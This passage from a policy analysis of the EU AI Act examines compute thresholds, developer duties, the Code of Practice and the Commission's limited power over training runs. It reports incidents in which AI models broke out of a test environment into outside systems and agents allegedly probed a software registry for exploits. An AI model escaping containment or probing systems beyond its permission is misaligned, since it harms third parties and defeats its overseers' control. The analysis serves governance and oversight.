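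Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, without specifying whether to raise or lower it. The threshold should rise if its purpose is to find the most advanced models. The Joint Research Centre study suggested aiming for the top 10 to 20, and on Epoch AI's middle projection even a threshold of 10^26 would soon cover more than that. If the purpose is to find models that can do a particular kind of damage, the threshold should fall as algorithms improve, as Behrens and colleagues wanted. A model that can help someone make a pathogen is still dangerous after a better model comes out. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities favours the first purpose, but the harms the Commission lists fit the second at least as well.

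### A third tier for "severe systemic risk"

The Centre for Future Generations called for stronger measures, including stricter rules for the largest models that would leave the existing threshold unchanged. Its *Advanced AI*, by Daan Juijn, proposed a third tier above the Act's current two, which are general-purpose models and those with systemic risk. Models above an additional compute threshold would be presumed to pose "severe systemic risk". Their developers would have to limit the dangerous capabilities that form during training and prevent hazardous models from spreading before release.

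These requirements address Conjecture's worries about training and leaks, but Juijn proposed conditions for training the largest models rather than a ban. His recommendation gave no figure for the new threshold. In a separate proposal for governments to monitor computing facilities jointly, he used thresholds of 10^26 FLOP for training runs and 10^20 operations per second for clusters. A cluster of that size could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about 12 days at full speed, so officials who learned of a run only after it had started would have little time to react.

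The Commission probably couldn't create such a tier by itself. Article 51 lets it amend the thresholds and add benchmarks, but Parliament and the Council would most likely have to change the law to create a new class of models with its own duties. They changed the law in 2026, but the amended Article 51 still has no third tier.

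## What developers must do and what regulators can stop

Developers of models with systemic risk must test and secure those models, reduce their risks and report serious incidents. They must also provide the documentation that the AI Act requires for every general-purpose model. The European Commission can demand information, run its own tests and order a model off the EU market. But no article of the Act expressly lets the Commission stop a training run, the power that mattered most to Conjecture.

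### The duties compared with Conjecture's scheme

Article 53 applies to every general-purpose model. The developer must keep technical documentation, including test results and a description of the training process, and show it to the AI Office on request, according to *Article 53*, the European Commission's official online text. The developer must also tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data.

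Article 55, as reprinted by RGPD, adds four duties for developers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing; assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level; report serious incidents without undue delay; and protect the model and its hardware against attack.

| Duty under the Act | Conjecture's counterpart | Which was stricter |
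|---|---|---|
| Keep documentation and show it on request | Registration and an audit of plans and procedures | Conjecture |
| Evaluate the model, including adversarial tests | Tests on checkpoints, with a halt if one fails | Conjecture |
| Assess and reduce systemic risk throughout the model's life | A risk assessment before training | Conjecture before training, the Act after release |
| Report serious incidents | None among the main steps | The Act |
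| Protect the model and its hardware | None for saved checkpoints | The Act |

The gap is widest on testing. Under Article 55, the developer tests its own model. If the results are bad, it must reduce the risk but does not necessarily have to stop.

The Act is stricter on security, which is odd because fear of leaks was one of Conjecture's main reasons for halting runs early. Article 55 would require the London company in the earlier example to protect its dangerous checkpoint, if the article's duties already apply during training.

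### When the duties begin

The Act's wording is ambiguous about whether its rules apply before a model is released. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release, and Article 2(8) puts such work outside the Act's scope, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out. On that reading, developers have no obligations under the Act until the model reaches the EU market. But Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use, and according to the preamble, developers should manage these risks throughout the model's lifecycle.

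The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define a model's lifecycle as starting with the large pre-training run, so a developer has to assess and reduce systemic risk continuously from then on.

The two readings are compatible if the duties depend on what the developer intends. The guidelines refer to companies that train a model "with a view to placing it on the market". A company that plans to sell its model in Europe would have to manage the risk from the first day of training, while one that trains a model as an experiment and then deletes it would have no duties. This is probably the best reading, but it leaves an obvious loophole for a company that says it hasn't decided whether to sell. The guidelines also don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

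Models that stay inside the company are a harder case. The Commission treats internal use like a release if it is essential to providing a product or service to others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. An unreleased model that decides which European customers to suspend would count. One that only helps researchers design the next model probably wouldn't, although a regulator could argue that the next model is the product. Conjecture had named internal use as one of the dangers of a finished model, so it would consider this a serious gap.

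The guidelines close part of the gap by treating everything a developer makes from one pre-training run as the same model. If a company sells one version and keeps a more capable version for itself, the duties cover both. The duties don't extend in this way to a model from a new pre-training run.

Developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, when the duties took effect.

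### Who decides whether to proceed

The Act doesn't specify how much risk is too much. The Code of Practice, a 2025 document that developers may sign to show that they comply with the Act, addresses this in its safety and security chapter. Each signatory writes a framework that defines in advance which levels of risk it will accept from its models. The framework has to cover chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

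The signatory then promises to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. If it doesn't, it has to add safeguards, hold the model back or withdraw it as necessary, and assess the risks again before going on. The promise covers development, so a signatory that discovers an unacceptable risk halfway through training should deal with it before continuing. Under the Code, signatories should also run lighter tests at set points during development, which they can define by the amount of training compute. On paper, these tests come close to Conjecture's checkpoint tests.

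The difference is that under the Code, the developer makes the judgement. Suppose the London company has signed the Code, and its third checkpoint turns out to be able to break into networks. The company compares the result with its own limits. It might stop, or it might decide that the ability falls just short of the limit, or that filters and restricted access will make the model acceptable by release. Even honest managers would find it hard to ignore that the company has already paid for three-quarters of the run and that its competitors are still training.

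The Code is still stronger than the promises companies made at the Seoul summit, because signatories have to give the AI Office their frameworks and a report on each model. If a company sets limits that are far too lenient, officials can see them and object. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code.

Developers must meet the Act's duties whether or not they sign the Code. If they sign, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code, and it may reduce a fine in return for commitments they have carried out. A developer that doesn't sign must explain how it complies by other means, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information and access. Signing doesn't create a legal presumption that a developer complies. Only harmonised standards, the detailed technical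 norms meant to replace the Code, can do that.

### Open-weight models

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware. Article 53 exempts developers of some of these models from keeping documentation for officials and for companies that build on the models, but they must still have a copyright policy and summarize their training data. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, so their developers have the same duties whether the model is open or closed. Behrens and colleagues wanted governments to go further and stop developers from openly releasing any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

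The Commission reads the exemption narrowly. A licence doesn't qualify if it permits only research, requires payment for commercial use or requires extra permission above a certain number of users. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires such permission, so even the small models in that family probably wouldn't qualify.

People who modify a model after downloading it mostly have no duties of this kind. Under the guidelines, they normally become responsible as developers only if they use more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the Act's threshold for a new model. Removing a model's safety training takes only a tiny fraction of that.

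Recalling an open model wouldn't help much either, because the Commission could get the developer to take down the official download but couldn't retrieve copies people had already downloaded. The important decision comes before release, and under the Code the developer makes it.

### The Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to enforce all these duties. Article 91 lets it request documents and information. Article 92 lets it demand access to a model and evaluate the model itself, for example when a developer's answers are insufficient. Article 93 lets it require a developer to comply, to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

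Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million, so one with €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A company that believes it is about to overtake its rivals might accept a fine of that size. A recall would be worse for the company because it would also lose its European customers for that model.

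None of these powers clearly applies to a training run. A company can only withdraw or recall a product that is already on the market. An order to reduce risk is broader, and the Commission could argue that pausing training is sometimes the only way to reduce a risk. That would be reasonable, but the Act doesn't mention pausing training, and no court appears to have considered the argument. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that the Commission can evaluate models before release, which would at least let officials find a problem in time. To stop the run, they would still need the developer's cooperation or a bolder reading of Article 93.

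### OpenAI's incident report

The Act's first serious test came in July 2026, before regulators' powers took effect. While OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in-house, the models broke out of the test environment and into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed this publicly and to the AI Office, according to Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. But Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Both accounts can be true if the post came before OpenAI's disclosure to the AI Office.

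Herbosch considers the July incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be. Under the Commission's guidelines, serious cybersecurity breaches are reportable, including cyberattacks and a model copying its own parameters out of the company. Other incidents are reportable only if they lead to a harm listed in the Act, such as serious damage to health, property or critical infrastructure, so an alarming event that does little damage may not qualify.

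OpenAI appears to have used some of that room. In May its agents interacted with RubyGems, a public software registry, and independent security researchers later alleged that the agents had looked for ways to exploit a flaw there. A Commission spokesman confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI had filed no report. OpenAI also did not report that its agents had used a German-language website as an improvised chat forum. Euractiv suspects that the company interprets "serious incident" narrowly.

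OpenAI says that the agents at RubyGems carried out harmless tasks and fetched public information, and that it couldn't confirm the researchers' allegations. If that is right, it may have had nothing to report. But the company decides how serious an incident was, often from records that nobody else has. Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* at the end of November that companies still decide how, when and what to report. This is largely true in practice in Europe too, although companies there have a legal duty to report.

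The July incident also exposed uncertainty about how the Act applies to testing before release. The Commission told Soares that the duties run from the start of pre-training until the model's retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, replied that the Act is product legislation and that experts have no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before release. Article 2(8) keeps "testing in real world conditions" within the Act's scope, but that phrase describes deliberate trials outside the laboratory, so it is a poor fit for a model that was supposed to stay inside and got out.

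The guidelines' broad concept of a model gives the Commission a better argument. If the escaped models shared a pre-training run with one that OpenAI already sold in Europe, they were legally the same model, and the duties applied. If they came from a new run, the argument is weaker. Either way, taking a product off the market does little about a test that goes wrong inside a company. A more useful measure, which Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggested to Soares, would be for regulators to require a developer to restrict a model's internet access until the developer has fixed the safety problem.

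### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office has mostly requested information so far. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reported that the Office sent its first requests to more than thirty developers on 24 August. Some concerned the security and risks of the most advanced models, and others copyright and missing training data summaries. As Mätzler describes, the Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

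In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The requests followed the July incident and a similar one in which an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. The companies had volunteered documents, but the Office found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring. The August requests covered the same subjects, so the ones she disclosed may not have been new.

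No fine, restriction or recall appears to be public yet. Four months is a short time for an investigation, and the Commission is still writing its procedures. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules under which each of six investigative steps would restart the five-year time limit for a fine, up to a maximum of ten years. That would help officials build a careful case, but ten years is a very long time in AI development.

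The 2026 amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, made little difference to these duties. The Commission's online text marks the passages that the law changed, and none are in Article 53. Enforcement for general-purpose models began on schedule. The law postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside products that other laws already regulate. From 2 December 2026, it also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

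Staffing is a bigger problem. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is about one person per developer that received a request in August, and a developer may have several models. The Centre for Future Generations has warned that the Office could become a "paper tiger", and Benifei told Soares that the Office needs more resources, technical expertise and political backing.

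Thirty-six people can probably read what developers send them and examine a few models closely, especially since the Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts. They couldn't test every large model repeatedly during training, which Conjecture's scheme would have required. The Commission admits that outside evaluation is still developing and that evaluators' methods may be inconsistent. The Office therefore has to rely heavily on what companies disclose, which makes the unreported incidents more worrying.

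### Amodei's proposal for a power over training

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed an American law that would let the government block risky training, a power the EU's law lacks. He opposes a general pause, but he also wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

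The EU already requires risk assessments, and the Code provides for outside testing. The new part is the power over training, which would move the final decision from the developer to the government. This power is more like Conjecture's halt than its Horizon Threshold, since companies could train models of any size unless the government objected. Amodei's proposal, like Conjecture's, would need a standard for what counts as too risky and officials who can apply it. His company also has an interest in the rules its rivals must follow, although it would have to follow them too.

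An American law would have a large advantage over a European one because the leading American companies train most of their models in the United States. The US government could stop a training run directly, while the Commission can mainly threaten to keep the finished model out of Europe. When journalists asked about Amodei's first essay on the subject in September, a Commission spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. That is fair for models on the market, but it greatly overstates the EU's power over models in training.
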